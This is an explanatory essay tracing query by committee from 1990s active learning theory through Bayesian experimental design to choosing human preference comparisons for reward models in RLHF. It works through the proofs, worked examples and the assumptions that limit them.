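# Query by committee: from 1990s learning theory to reward learning in AI alignment

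## Choosing which questions to ask: the background

Query by committee (QBC) is a method for deciding which examples a person should label when labels are expensive. Several models train on the same data, and the person first labels the examples on which their predictions differ. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed it in 1992 for very simple classifiers. By 2017, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, had taken up the idea. They trained several models of human preference and used the models' disagreement to pick which pairs of behaviours to show to a human judge.

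Alignment researchers needed to know whether disagreement between models can show which labels are worth collecting. Statisticians and learning theorists had already worked on versions of that question for decades, and had proved some guarantees and run into some failures. How much of that work reached the alignment researchers, and how much of it still held for their problem, are separate questions.

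Labels can take a lot of time or money to collect. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that marking the phonemes in one minute of recorded speech takes nearly seven hours. In alignment, the usual label is a person's judgement of which of two answers is better. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such judgement costs about $1.30, which they consider conservative. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at roughly $500,000.

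One obvious way to avoid the expense is to let a language model do the judging. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents for each comparison that language models both wrote and judged. At every budget where they tried both synthetic and human comparisons, up to 1,000 dollars, training on the synthetic ones worked as well or better. But the benefit of synthetic data levelled off within a few hundred dollars, while human data kept helping. On one of the two tasks, human data beat the best synthetic result for two of three base models once the budget reached 13,000 dollars. So human labels still seem worth buying in bulk for at least some tasks, and choosing well which comparisons to label might save substantial money there.

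### Active learning

In active learning, the algorithm chooses which examples get labelled. Each request for a label is called a query. The oracle is whatever answers the queries, either a person or, in many experiments, a program standing in for one.

Choosing which points to label helps even in toy problems. Settles generated 400 points from two overlapping clouds and trained a classifier on 30 labeled points. The classifier got 70% of the rest right when those 30 were chosen at random, and 90% when they were chosen where it was least certain. On a real task, telling newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, the gap after 30 labels was smaller, with 73% accuracy for random selection and 81% for selection by uncertainty.

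The algorithm ranks candidate queries using a score called an acquisition function. In these examples, the queries that a single model is least sure about rank highest. QBC instead ranks queries by how much several models disagree about them. Any set of models fitted to the same task is an ensemble, and it is called a committee when the algorithm uses the models' disagreement to choose queries.

The candidates can come from different places. An algorithm can construct them from scratch, which works well when the oracle is a laboratory. Settles describes a robot that designed and ran its own yeast experiments at a hundredth of the cost of randomly generated ones. The approach worked less well when Baum and Lang tried it with people in 1992, because many of the handwritten characters their program composed were unreadable hybrids. Candidates can also arrive in a stream, one at a time from their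 natural source, so that the algorithm must decide immediately whether to ask about each one. QBC began in this setting, and Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, point out that natural examples may avoid Baum and Lang's problem. Most applications, though, start from a fixed pool of unlabelled examples, and the algorithm ranks the whole pool before choosing which to ask about.

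### A hidden threshold

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a guessing game that Freund and colleagues use. A number $w$ is hidden between 0 and 1. A player may name any point $x$ and ask whether $w$ is at or below it, and always gets a correct yes or no answer.

Each possible value of $w$ is a hypothesis. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any answers, and here it is uniform. Suppose the answer at 0.5 is yes and the answer at 0.25 is no. Then $w$ lies between 0.25 and 0.5. That interval is the version space, the set of hypotheses that agree with every answer so far. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis given the answers. Because true answers only rule out hypotheses, the posterior here is the prior restricted to the version space and rescaled.

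Some questions are now worthless, such as asking about 0.7. Information gain puts a number on this. It is the expected fall in uncertainty about the hypothesis from one answer, in bits, and if $p$ is the current probability of a yes, it equals

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Asking at 0.7 gains no information because the answer is certain to be yes. A question that splits off one tenth of the remaining interval gains 0.47 bits. Asking at the midpoint, 0.375, gains one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

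A player who always asks at the midpoint halves the interval each time, so ten queries shrink it to 1/1024 of its starting length. Random questions do far worse, because most of them soon fall where the answer is already known. After $n$ random labels the expected length of the interval is $2/(n+2)$, so matching ten midpoint queries takes roughly 2,000 random ones. The label complexity, the number of labels needed to reach error $\varepsilon$, grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for the midpoint strategy and like $1/\varepsilon$ for random labels. Much of the theory of active learning is about when logarithmic growth still holds in less trivial problems.

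The game also suggests why disagreement might be useful. Two hypotheses drawn at random from the version space, say $w = 0.3$ and $w = 0.45$, predict different answers only for points between 0.3 and 0.45. Every such point lies inside the version space, where a label still carries information, so we can find an informative question by comparing predictions, without computing an entropy.

All this assumes that the problem is realizable, which means that some hypothesis available to the learner is exactly right, and that the oracle makes no mistakes. These are strong assumptions, and Freund and colleagues name the absence of noise as the main restriction on their results. A single wrong answer can permanently remove the true value from the version space. For example, if $w$ is 0.6 and the oracle wrongly answers yes at 0.5, the learner makes every later query in the wrong half.

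### Two kinds of uncertainty

People's judgements of quality vary, so a learner that relies on them has to allow for two kinds of uncertainty. More labels can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the answers.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more labels can reduce it. A model that has learned to judge answers from thousands of comparisons about cooking and travel would have this kind of uncertainty about two draft proofs in topology, and some labels on proofs would help. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains however many labels are collected, for example because people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found annotators split over two answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer gave 356 words of factors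 to consider, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another thousand labels would give a precise estimate of the share of people who prefer the long answer, but would not make the next person's choice any easier to predict.

Such splits are common. In the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, annotators disagreed on 39% and 24% of the pairs, more often because of taste or a vague prompt than because an annotator made a mistake.

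But the line between the two kinds depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with a coin toss, which counts as random only until someone knows the coin's full physical state. By the same reasoning, a model that knew who was answering could predict part of the split over necklaces, though probably not all of it, because people also contradict themselves. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator in PRISM, a widely used preference dataset, gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar-prompt pairs they had rated.

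More labels do not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which every training example comes from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while the labels everywhere else depend on a single hidden bit. The uncertainty about that bit is epistemic by the field's usual mathematical measure, but no number of examples from the training region reduces it, while one label from outside the region removes it. This is encouraging for anyone who can choose the queries, because it shows that where a label comes from can matter more than how many labels there are.

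A single model's predicted probability does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since it may be fifty-fifty for both the proofs and the necklace. The hope is that a committee's members will all predict something near fifty-fifty for the necklace but disagree about the proofs. Trained neural networks may not behave this way. Young proves that in one idealised training regime the members converge on the same prediction even though epistemic uncertainty remains. Young also proves that in another, the differences between their predictions come only from the random starting values of training, and the training settings determine how large those differences are.

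### Rewards from comparisons

Comparisons became important in alignment because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people shown two answers can say which they prefer. A reward model is trained on human judgements to score behaviour or text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a system to score well on a reward model learned from people's comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the general procedure as a loop. The system produces behaviour, the oracle compares pairs of examples, and the reward model trains on the answers. The system then trains to earn a higher score, which produces new behaviour to ask about. For language models, the reward model is often a language model too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical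 survey, describes how developers replace the final output layer of a pretrained model with one that gives a single number.

The people who answer never supply that number, only the name of the winner. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, connects the two by making the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

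If two options have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being chosen. If one reward is higher by 1, the probability of choosing that option is about 0.73. A gap of 2 gives about 0.88, and a gap of 3 about 0.95. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of these probabilities. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If the model gives A a reward 1 higher than B's and the person picks B, which had a probability of about 0.27, the training step reduces the gap.

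### A comparison is a binary label

Predicting which of two answers a person will prefer can be treated as a binary classification problem. The example is the pair (A, B), and its label is 1 if the person prefers A and 0 otherwise. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used this to apply a method for choosing classification queries to preferences. Apart from noise, the label depends only on the difference $r(A) - r(B)$, so they could treat that difference as the function to learn and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

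Liu and colleagues note that when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, fitting it becomes logistic regression on the feature differences between the two answers. Without noise, this is a perceptron, a classifier that adds up weighted features and uses the sign of the sum. Freund and colleagues proved that, under conditions on how the examples are distributed, the error of QBC on perceptrons falls exponentially with the number of queries.

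Learning a person's preferences can reduce to the same guessing game. Suppose a person puts an unknown weight $w$ on brevity and $1-w$ on accuracy. Answer A is more accurate by $a$ points, and answer B is briefer by $b$ points. The person prefers A when $(1-w)a > wb$, that is, when $w$ is below $a/(a+b)$. Each comparison therefore tests whether $w$ is below a threshold, which is 0.5 when $a = b$. If one answer is both more accurate and briefer, the person's choice is certain and reveals nothing about $w$. Someone who can choose the pairs could find $w$ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, which would take about ten comparisons instead of the two thousand needed with random thresholds.

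### What is different about RLHF

That calculation assumed a person who always chooses the answer with the higher reward. If $w = 0.6$ and $a = b = 1$, answer B's reward is higher by 0.2, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives it only a 55% chance of being chosen. Real annotators are noisy too. Two members of Banerjee and colleagues' team labelled the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons. Chance alone would produce agreement about half the time.

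The models have also changed. The 1997 analysis assumes that the algorithm can draw hypotheses at random from the version space. A reward model built on LLaMA 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, passes 4,096 features to its last layer, and nobody can sample exactly from all the parameter settings of such a network that fit the data. Committee members built from the same pretrained model also start out nearly identical.

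Finally, Freund and colleagues drew their examples from a fixed distribution, whereas in RLHF the examples come from the system being trained and change as it changes. Lambert describes a working assumption among developers that comparisons of outputs from the current family of models are the most useful. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists unusual outputs from the trained system among the common sources of error in preference data. So new candidates keep appearing, and earlier answers influence some of them. A language model can also generate new candidates on request, as Baum and Lang's program did, but people can read the ones a language model writes.

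## The query by committee algorithm and its proof, 1990 to 1997

### Making up examples or filtering them

Around 1990, Eric Baum and Kevin Lang wrote a program that constructed queries for neural networks, while David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner selected theirs from a stream of natural examples, as query by committee later did.

In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang start with one positive and one negative example. The correct answer changes somewhere on the straight line between them, where the boundary of one of the target network's hidden units crosses the line. The program queries the midpoint, keeps the half that still contains the change, and repeats. This is the guessing game with the hidden threshold, played along a line through the input space. Once the program has found enough points on the same boundary, it can solve for the hidden unit's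 weights.

The method worked very well with another program as the oracle. In each of five trials on random target networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, Baum and Lang found at least 197 of the hidden units and reached 98% accuracy or better. On a smaller target with 30 hidden units, the method reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half, while ordinary training was still stuck at 90% accuracy on the training data after 150 hours.

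Bisection also explains why people later had to label unreadable characters. On a line from an image of a 5 to an image of a 7, the program searches for the point where one digit turns into the other. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between the two digits, and reports that people's answers were very inconsistent. It adds that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept's boundary lies. Real images would therefore probably have solved only part of the problem, because any method that searches for the boundary will ask about the cases people find hardest.

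In *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, Atlas, Cohn and colleagues took their queries from the natural stream of examples. They defined a region of uncertainty, which contains every input on which at least two hypotheses in the version space disagree. The earlier labels already determine the answer outside this region, so the learner only needs to ask about examples inside it. If a tenth of the stream falls inside, one label from there is about as useful as ten random ones. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner kept the same definition of the region in their 1994 journal article.

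The hard part is finding the region. Atlas and colleagues trained two networks on the same labels. To make the networks disagree, they also trained one to classify a large number of random background inputs as negative and the other to classify them as positive. Inputs on which the two networks differed were the candidates for labelling. Atlas and colleagues rejected the simpler approach of training one network and asking about inputs where its output is close to neither 0 nor 1, because a trained network tends to become overconfident about regions it has not seen.

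They tested this on predicting whether an electrical power system was at risk of overload. The error was 0.86% with 3,000 random training points, and 0.56% when 1,500 points were random and the pair of networks chose the other 1,500.

This pair is already a kind of committee, but its members are trained to differ as much as possible. Their disagreement on a point shows only that at least one consistent hypothesis disagrees with the rest, not how many do. A point that splits the version space in half therefore counts the same as one on which a single hypothesis in a million disagrees, although the first point's label carries far more information.

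### A committee drawn at random

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) starts from the ideal query, which splits the version space in half and so gains one bit of information. In 1956, Lindley had proposed judging experiments by their expected information. For most models, however, nobody can compute how much of the version space lies on each side of a query. Training normally produces a single point in the version space, from which we can learn little about the space's shape.

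Their solution was to draw $2k$ hypotheses at random from the version space to form a committee. The algorithm looks for an input that $k$ members classify as positive and $k$ as negative, requests its label, and draws a new committee from what remains of the version space. An even split in a large committee indicates that the version space itself splits almost evenly.

The hidden-threshold game, which Seung and colleagues call high-low, shows how well this works with only two members. Suppose the version space is an interval of length $L$. The two members are thresholds drawn at random from it, so they are $L/3$ apart on average. They disagree only about inputs that fall between them, and inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, so a new input becomes a query with probability $L/3$. Each member misclassifies a new input with the same probability, because the hidden number is also equally likely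 to be anywhere in the interval.

Now suppose an input cuts the interval into fractions $F$ and $1-F$. The two members land on opposite sides with probability $2F(1-F)$, so the committee favours inputs near the middle. Averaging the information gain over the inputs that get through gives

$$\int_0^1 6F(1-F)\,\bigl[-F\ln F-(1-F)\ln(1-F)\bigr]\,dF=\frac{7}{12}\text{ nat}\approx 0.84\text{ bit}.$$

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. Each query therefore multiplies the interval's length by a typical factor of $e^{-7/12}$, or 0.56, compared with 0.5 for perfect bisection. Shrinking the interval to 1/1024 takes about twelve queries, compared with ten for the midpoint strategy and about two thousand random labels.

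Most of the benefit comes from not asking about inputs whose label is already known. A random input inside the interval yields half a nat of information on average, or 0.72 bit, slightly less than the 0.84 bit from an input the committee selects.

Larger committees help only a little. The same calculation for $2k$ members gives an information gain of $\frac{1}{k+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{2k+2}$ nats per label, which is 0.89 bit for four members and 0.92 bit for six, and approaches one bit as the committee grows. However, a new input splits the committee evenly with probability only $L/(2k+1)$. Going from two members to four therefore gains about 6% more information per label but makes the wait for each query two thirds longer.

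Seung and colleagues acknowledge that the time to find a query grows as the inverse of the error. In the example above, by the time the interval has length 1/1024, a committee of two rejects about 3,000 inputs for every one it accepts. They suggest that constructing queries directly may be better in this respect, and mention a method for perceptrons that does only slightly worse per label and finds queries much faster. So the algorithm only makes sense when getting and checking unlabelled examples takes almost no effort compared with labelling.

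Their other test case was a perceptron learning to imitate another perceptron. They used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and added a simplifying assumption about how the committees at different times relate to each other. Computer simulations agreed with the results. With random examples, the information gain falls towards zero and the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples. With a committee of two, by their formula, the gain levels off at about 0.75 bit per query and the error falls exponentially. At that rate, halving the error of a perceptron with ten weights would take roughly 13 queries, however small the error already is.

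The advantage appeared only as the number of examples per weight grew. At first, the committee's error was almost the same as with random examples. This makes sense because nearly every early example is informative, so a filter has little to remove.

### High information gain is not enough

Later in 1992, Freund, Seung and colleagues showed in *Information, prediction, and query by committee* that simply maximising information gain can fail badly, even though both test cases suggest that a learner should do so. Their counterexample is the hidden-threshold game with two or more thresholds.

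Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be two hidden numbers between 0 and 1. Each example consists of an index $i$, equally likely to be 1 or 2, and a number $x$, and the question is whether $w_i \le x$. The version space is a rectangle whose sides are the intervals still possible for $w_1$ and $w_2$. Querying the midpoint of either side always gains exactly one bit of information, the most any query can gain.

A learner that only maximises information gain may therefore query $w_1$ every time. After ten queries it has gained ten bits, the maximum possible, and has narrowed $w_1$ to an interval of length 1/1024. But it has learned nothing about $w_2$, so it still gets a third of the examples about $w_2$ wrong. Its overall error has fallen from 1/3 to about 1/6, and more queries about $w_1$ cannot bring it below 1/6. The error stays this high because it depends on the rectangle's perimeter, while the information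 gained depends only on the area.

A committee that filters natural examples does not get stuck like this. After those ten queries, two random members almost never disagree about an example involving $w_1$, since their values for it lie within 1/1024 of each other. They still disagree about a third of the examples involving $w_2$, so the next query will concern $w_2$ with probability 1024/1025. The filter selects these examples without any rule for balancing the two thresholds, because they are the ones that still cause disagreement. They are also the examples on which the learner would make mistakes.

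This protection depends on accepting or rejecting each example as it arrives. An algorithm that collects a large pool and always picks the example with the highest disagreement score can lose the protection, because the score does not reflect how common that kind of example is.

Freund and colleagues' 1997 paper recounts another, more general reason to prefer natural examples. In 1990, Eisenberg and Rivest proved that constructed queries are nearly useless for many natural problems if the learner knows nothing about the distribution of future examples. After any small number of queries, an adversary could change the target slightly and move most of the test examples to where the change matters. Free access to unlabelled examples prevents this, because the learner can see where the examples fall.

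### The algorithm and the theorem

The version of the algorithm that Freund and colleagues analysed in 1997 has a committee of two. The user chooses an acceptable error $\varepsilon$ and an acceptable probability of failure $\delta$. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Take the next unlabelled example.
2. Draw two hypotheses at random from the posterior.
3. If they predict the same label, discard the example.
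4. If they disagree, ask for the label and remove every hypothesis that contradicts it.

It stops after a long enough run of discarded examples. With $n$ labels collected so far, the run has to be longer than

$$t_n=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{\pi^2(n+1)^2}{3\delta}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the algorithm stops after 419 agreements in a row if it has made no queries, and after 1,342 if it has made a hundred. It then predicts by drawing a random hypothesis from the final version space. The expected error of this method is at most twice that of the best possible rule.

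If the algorithm stops, its error is probably small, since two members that disagreed on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples would be unlikely to agree so many times in a row. The proof had to show that the algorithm does stop and that it queries few labels before then.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives conditions for this. One is that the set of hypotheses has a finite VC dimension $d$, which is the largest number of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination. For a single threshold, $d$ is 1. The other is that the expected information gain of the committee's next query is always above some fixed number of bits $g>0$, whatever labels have come before. Then, with probability above $1-\delta$, the final error is below $\varepsilon$, the number of unlabelled examples is below

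$$m_0=\max\left(\frac{4d}{e\delta},\ \frac{160(d+1)}{g\varepsilon}\max\left(6,\ \ln\frac{80(d+1)}{\varepsilon\delta^2 g}\right)^2\right),$$

and the number of labels is below

$$n_0=\frac{10(d+1)}{g}\ln\frac{4m_0}{\delta}.$$

The number of examples grows roughly like $1/\varepsilon$, as in ordinary learning from random examples, but the number of labels grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

### Why the queries become rarer

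The proof compares two totals. Suppose the algorithm has looked at $m$ examples and asked for labels on $n$ of them.

Each query yields more than $g$ bits of information on average, so the expected total from $n$ queries is more than $gn$ bits. The actual total can be lower, but Freund and colleagues show that the chance of it falling below $gn/2$ bits is at most $e^{-gn/10}$.

The labels of all $m$ examples together contain a limited amount of information. In the game with one hidden threshold, $m$ points cut the line into $m+1$ pieces, so there are only $m+1$ possible sets of answers, and learning which one is correct gives at most $\log_2(m+1)$ bits. In general, hypotheses with VC dimension $d$ can label $m$ points in at most about $(em/d)^d$ ways, so the total grows no faster than about $d\log_2 m$.

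The labels the algorithm asked for are a subset of all the labels, so they cannot contain more information than the whole set. With a small allowance for chance, this gives

$$\frac{gn}{2}\le (d+1)\log_2\frac{em}{d}.$$

Doubling the number of examples adds only $d+1$ bits to the right-hand side, so it allows at most $2(d+1)/g$ extra queries, whether $m$ starts at one thousand or one million. The stretches of discarded examples between queries must therefore grow until one is long enough for the algorithm to stop. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in their lecture notes *Selective Sampling*, describe two contradictory trends that can coexist only if these gaps grow. For one hidden threshold, each doubling of $m$ adds one bit and each query uses 0.84 bits, which allows only about 1.2 more queries per doubling.

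The proof assumes that the target is drawn from the prior, so once some labels have been seen, the target has the same distribution over the version space as a committee member. The chance that two members disagree about a new example therefore equals the chance that one member disagrees with the target. This lets the algorithm measure its error rate by counting disagreements on unlabelled examples, so a long gap between queries indicates low error.

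This equality seems to me­thodologically carry most of the weight in the proof, and it is also easy to lose.

If the committee members are more alike than independent random draws would be, they can agree almost everywhere and still be wrong. Young studied idealised networks that converge on the same prediction while epistemic uncertainty remains. These networks would satisfy the stopping rule however large their error was.

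### How loose the constants are

For $d=10$, $g=0.672$, an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.05, the theorem guarantees success with at most about 3,700 labels and 83 million unlabelled examples. A standard bound for learning from randomly chosen examples, which Freund and colleagues quote in the same paper, requires about 82,750 labels. On these guarantees, the committee needs about 22 times fewer labels but may look at a thousand times as many examples.

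Both bounds are far higher than what the algorithm would use. A game with ten hidden thresholds played at once also has $d=10$, and the committee still gains 0.84 bit per query, as it does with one threshold. The theorem guarantees an error of 0.01 within about 2,900 labels. A direct analysis of the game suggests that the committee should reach that error after about 65 labels and 1,700 unlabelled examples, and the cautious stopping rule would add a few dozen labels. Random labelling should need about 650 labels.

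So in this game the guarantee for the committee is several times worse than what random labelling achieves in practice. The theorem is good evidence about how the number of labels grows as the target error shrinks, but it does not establish how many labels to plan for or whether a committee is worth using at a particular accuracy.

### When the information gain stays high

The theorem is useful only for problems where the gain stays above some fixed $g$, and it does not always do so. Freund and colleagues describe a version space with two distant clumps, one of which holds almost all the probability. If most new examples separate the clumps, most of the committee's queries do too, and the answers to those queries are nearly certain in advance. If the smaller clump holds 0.1% of the probability, such a query gains about 0.01 bit. The researchers thought such cases would be very rare, but did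 not know what conditions would rule them out.

They could prove a lower bound when the version space is convex, meaning that it has no holes, dents or separate pieces. In the problem they analysed, a hypothesis is a point in a $d$-dimensional ball, and each example slices the ball with a flat plane at a uniformly random offset. The worst possible shape for the committee turns out to be two cones joined at their bases. Even then the gain stays above

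$$\frac19+\frac{7}{18\ln 2}\approx 0.672\text{ bit}$$

in any number of dimensions.

Random examples do much worse in high dimensions. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any plane through its centre, so a slice at a random offset usually cuts off very little, and its label provides almost no information. Two random committee members both tend to lie near the central plane, so a slice that separates them tends to pass near the centre too. This suggests that choosing queries matters most when there are many parameters.

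For actual perceptrons the result is weaker. The version space is then a patch on the surface of a sphere, and the proof flattens the patch onto a plane, which distorts it. The proof needs every remaining hypothesis to lie within a cone around some central direction. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of the cone's half-angle, the guaranteed gain is

$$0.672\,\alpha^{5d}\lambda_P^4\lambda_D,$$

where $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_D$ equal 1 when the prior and the distribution of examples are exactly uniform, and are smaller otherwise. If the prior can be off by a factor of two in either direction, $\lambda_P$ is 1/2 and the guaranteed gain drops by a factor of 16.

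The factor $\alpha^{5d}$ shrinks exponentially with dimension. With $d=10$, $\alpha=0.9$ and uniform distributions, the guaranteed gain is 0.0035 bit, and the theorem's limit on labels rises to about 900,000, over ten times the bound for random labels. The factor is about $10^{-89}$ even with $\alpha=0.99$ if there are 4,096 dimensions, the number of features in the LLaMA-based reward model's last layer.

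Labeling random examples until the cone is narrow, and only then querying, gets around this. Freund and colleagues need such a phase anyway. By their formula, reaching $\alpha=0.99$ in ten dimensions takes about 3,700 random labels, after which the theorem allows about 6,300 queries. The total of 10,000 is still an eighth of the bound for random labels alone. The cone has to get narrower as $d$ grows, and the number of random labels needed to make it narrow enough grows a little faster than $d^{1.5}$. The exponential factor is therefore a serious problem only for someone who starts querying before labeling a large random sample.

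In the 1992 paper, Freund and colleagues argued more broadly that any smooth model looks linear within a small enough version space, so the bound of 0.672 bit should also cover common neural networks. The argument was a sketch, and it applies only after many labels have shrunk the version space to a small region around the target. In 1997 the same team proved the result for perceptrons and listed its extension to other models as an open question.

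### The conditions

Altogether, the guarantee for perceptrons requires the following:

- Every answer is correct. The algorithm never returns to questions on which its members agree, so it has no way to discover a mistake. If the oracle gets one answer in twenty wrong, a run of 65 labels has about a 4% chance of containing no errors.
- The problem is realizable.
- The committee members are exact, independent random draws from the posterior. Freund and colleagues assume a subroutine that supplies these and do not count its running time. In their simulations, Seung and colleagues used an ordinary training algorithm to find one consistent perceptron, and then a random walk inside the version space to make the draw approximately random. Training several models from different starting points leaves out the random walk.
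- Unlabelled examples come independently from one fixed distribution, and the error is measured on that same distribution.
- The prior and the distribution of examples are close to uniform, and an initial set of random labels has already narrowed the version space to a cone.

Freund and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for an algorithm that uses the wrong prior, provided that no set of hypotheses is more than $\lambda$ times as likely under the true prior as under the assumed one. The number of unlabelled examples then grows by a factor of about $\lambda^2$, but the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of $\lambda$. In the example with $d=10$ and $g=0.672$, a prior that is wrong by a factor of ten raises the limit from 3,700 labels to about 4,500. The result does not cover a prior that gives the truth no probability, as happens when the problem is not realizable.

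Human judgements most obviously break the conditions that answers are correct and the target is realizable. In 1997 Freund and colleagues listed three cases they had not solved: labels that are sometimes corrupted, labels that are random given the example, and problems where there may be no correct hypothesis. A person whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model gives random labels, which is the second case. Freund and colleagues suggested that larger committees and finer measures of disagreement might help, but theorists only began to prove strong results about noisy active learning in the mid-2000s.

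In *Asking Intelligent Questions*, a doctoral thesis on the statistical mechanics of queries, Sollich (1995) studied learners whose hypotheses could not reproduce the target exactly. Choosing queries for maximum information sometimes led these learners to self-confirming hypotheses far from the truth, and even an infinite number of labels did not bring them to the best hypothesis available. This can happen because a learner that chooses its own queries relies on its model to decide where to look, while random examples keep testing it everywhere. Sollich found that letting the learner revise its choice of model as data came in reduced the problem.

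## Bayesian experimental design and measures of disagreement, 1956 to 2011

Seung and colleagues assumed that every label is correct, so each member of their committee predicted yes or no. Reward models predict probabilities because people's choices are noisy. Statisticians who design experiments have always had to allow for noise, and their work provides a way to score a query when committee members disagree about a probability.

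### The information in an experiment

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), Lindley used Shannon's entropy to compare experiments. Call the unknown quantity $\theta$, the experiment $x$ and its result $y$. The expected information is the average fall in entropy from the prior over $\theta$ to the posterior:

$$I(x)=H[\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[\theta\mid y,x].$$

Suppose a learner is 90% sure that a person likes short answers, and that people pick the kind they like nine times out of ten. The learner's uncertainty is 0.47 bit. If the person picks the short answer, which has probability 0.82, the learner becomes almost 99% sure and the uncertainty falls to about 0.1 bit. If the person picks the long one, the learner is left at fifty-fifty and the uncertainty rises to 1 bit. Averaged over the two answers, the uncertainty falls by 0.21 bit, to 0.26 bit. Although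 a surprising answer can increase uncertainty, the expected uncertainty after an answer is never higher than the uncertainty before it.

Lindley intended the measure for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", so using it doesn't require specifying how bad each mistake would be. Houlsby and colleagues give a similar reason for using it in machine learning, where the purpose of a learner's predictions and the cases it will face may be unknown in advance. The measure, now called mutual information, is still the standard one according to *Vendi Information Gain* (2025), which proposes a replacement.

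### Optimal design and the straight line

Statisticians have separately studied where to take measurements when the form of the model is already known. Machine learning researchers mostly learned of this work through Fedorov's book *Theory of Optimal Experiments* (1972). In the simplest case, each measurement is a weighted sum of known features of the input plus noise of constant variance, $y=\theta^\top\phi(x)+\text{noise}$. After $n$ measurements, the matrix $M=\sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$ determines how precisely the weights can be estimated.

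A D-optimal design makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible in volume, by choosing the inputs to achieve

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\ \det M.$$

A G-optimal design makes the prediction as precise as possible at the input where it is least precise:

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\ \max_{x}\ \phi(x)^\top M^{-1}\phi(x).$$

For a straight line on the interval from −1 to 1, the best design under both criteria takes half the measurements at each end. With 100 measurements and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the largest variance of the fitted line is then $2\sigma^2/100$. Spreading the measurements evenly gives about $4\sigma^2/100$, so an even spread needs about twice as many measurements for the same precision. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria always give the same optimal designs if a design may put any fraction of its measurements at each point.

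D-optimality is also close to Lindley's criterion. If the prior and the noise are Gaussian, the entropy of the posterior is half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, plus a constant. One more measurement at $x$ therefore gains

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{s^2(x)}{\sigma^2}\right)\ \text{bits},$$

where $s^2(x)$ is the current variance of the prediction at $x$, leaving out the noise. A committee drawn from the posterior could estimate $s^2(x)$ by the variance of its members' predictions. Because the noise is the same everywhere, picking the input with the largest variance is then exactly the same as picking the one with the largest information gain.

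The results $y$ do not appear in this formula, so an experimenter can plan all 100 measurements before taking the first. But in a classification problem like the hidden-threshold game, the best second question depends on the answer to the first.

### MacKay's warning

MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, applied these ideas to neural networks. The paper gives a different rule for choosing data for each of three goals: learning about the network's weights, learning about its output at particular inputs of interest, and learning which of two competing models is right. Choosing queries for information about outputs would help with Freund and colleagues' two-threshold example, where choosing them only for information about parameters can put every query on one threshold.

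Close to its trained weights, a network's output behaves approximately like a weighted sum of fixed features. The formulas for the straight line then apply, with the gradient of the output with respect to the weights replacing $\phi(x)$. In *Active Learning with Statistical Models* (1996), Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan pointed out that this takes a lot of computation, because each new example requires retraining the network and inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. A thousand weights give a matrix with a million entries. Seven billion, as in the LLaMA-based reward model, would give about $5\times10^{19}$.

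All three rules assume that the hypothesis space is correct, and MacKay warned in the abstract that this "may prove to be their main weakness".

The straight-line example shows how bad this can get. Suppose the true relationship is $y=x^2$. If every measurement is at −1 or 1, all the results are close to 1, so the fitted line is flat at a height of 1. It is off by 1 in the middle of the interval, and its mean squared error is 0.53 however many measurements there are. Evenly spread measurements give a flat line at a height of 1/3 and an error of 0.089, six times smaller. They also reveal the problem, because the points visibly miss the line, whereas measurements at the two ends fit the wrong model perfectly apart from noise.

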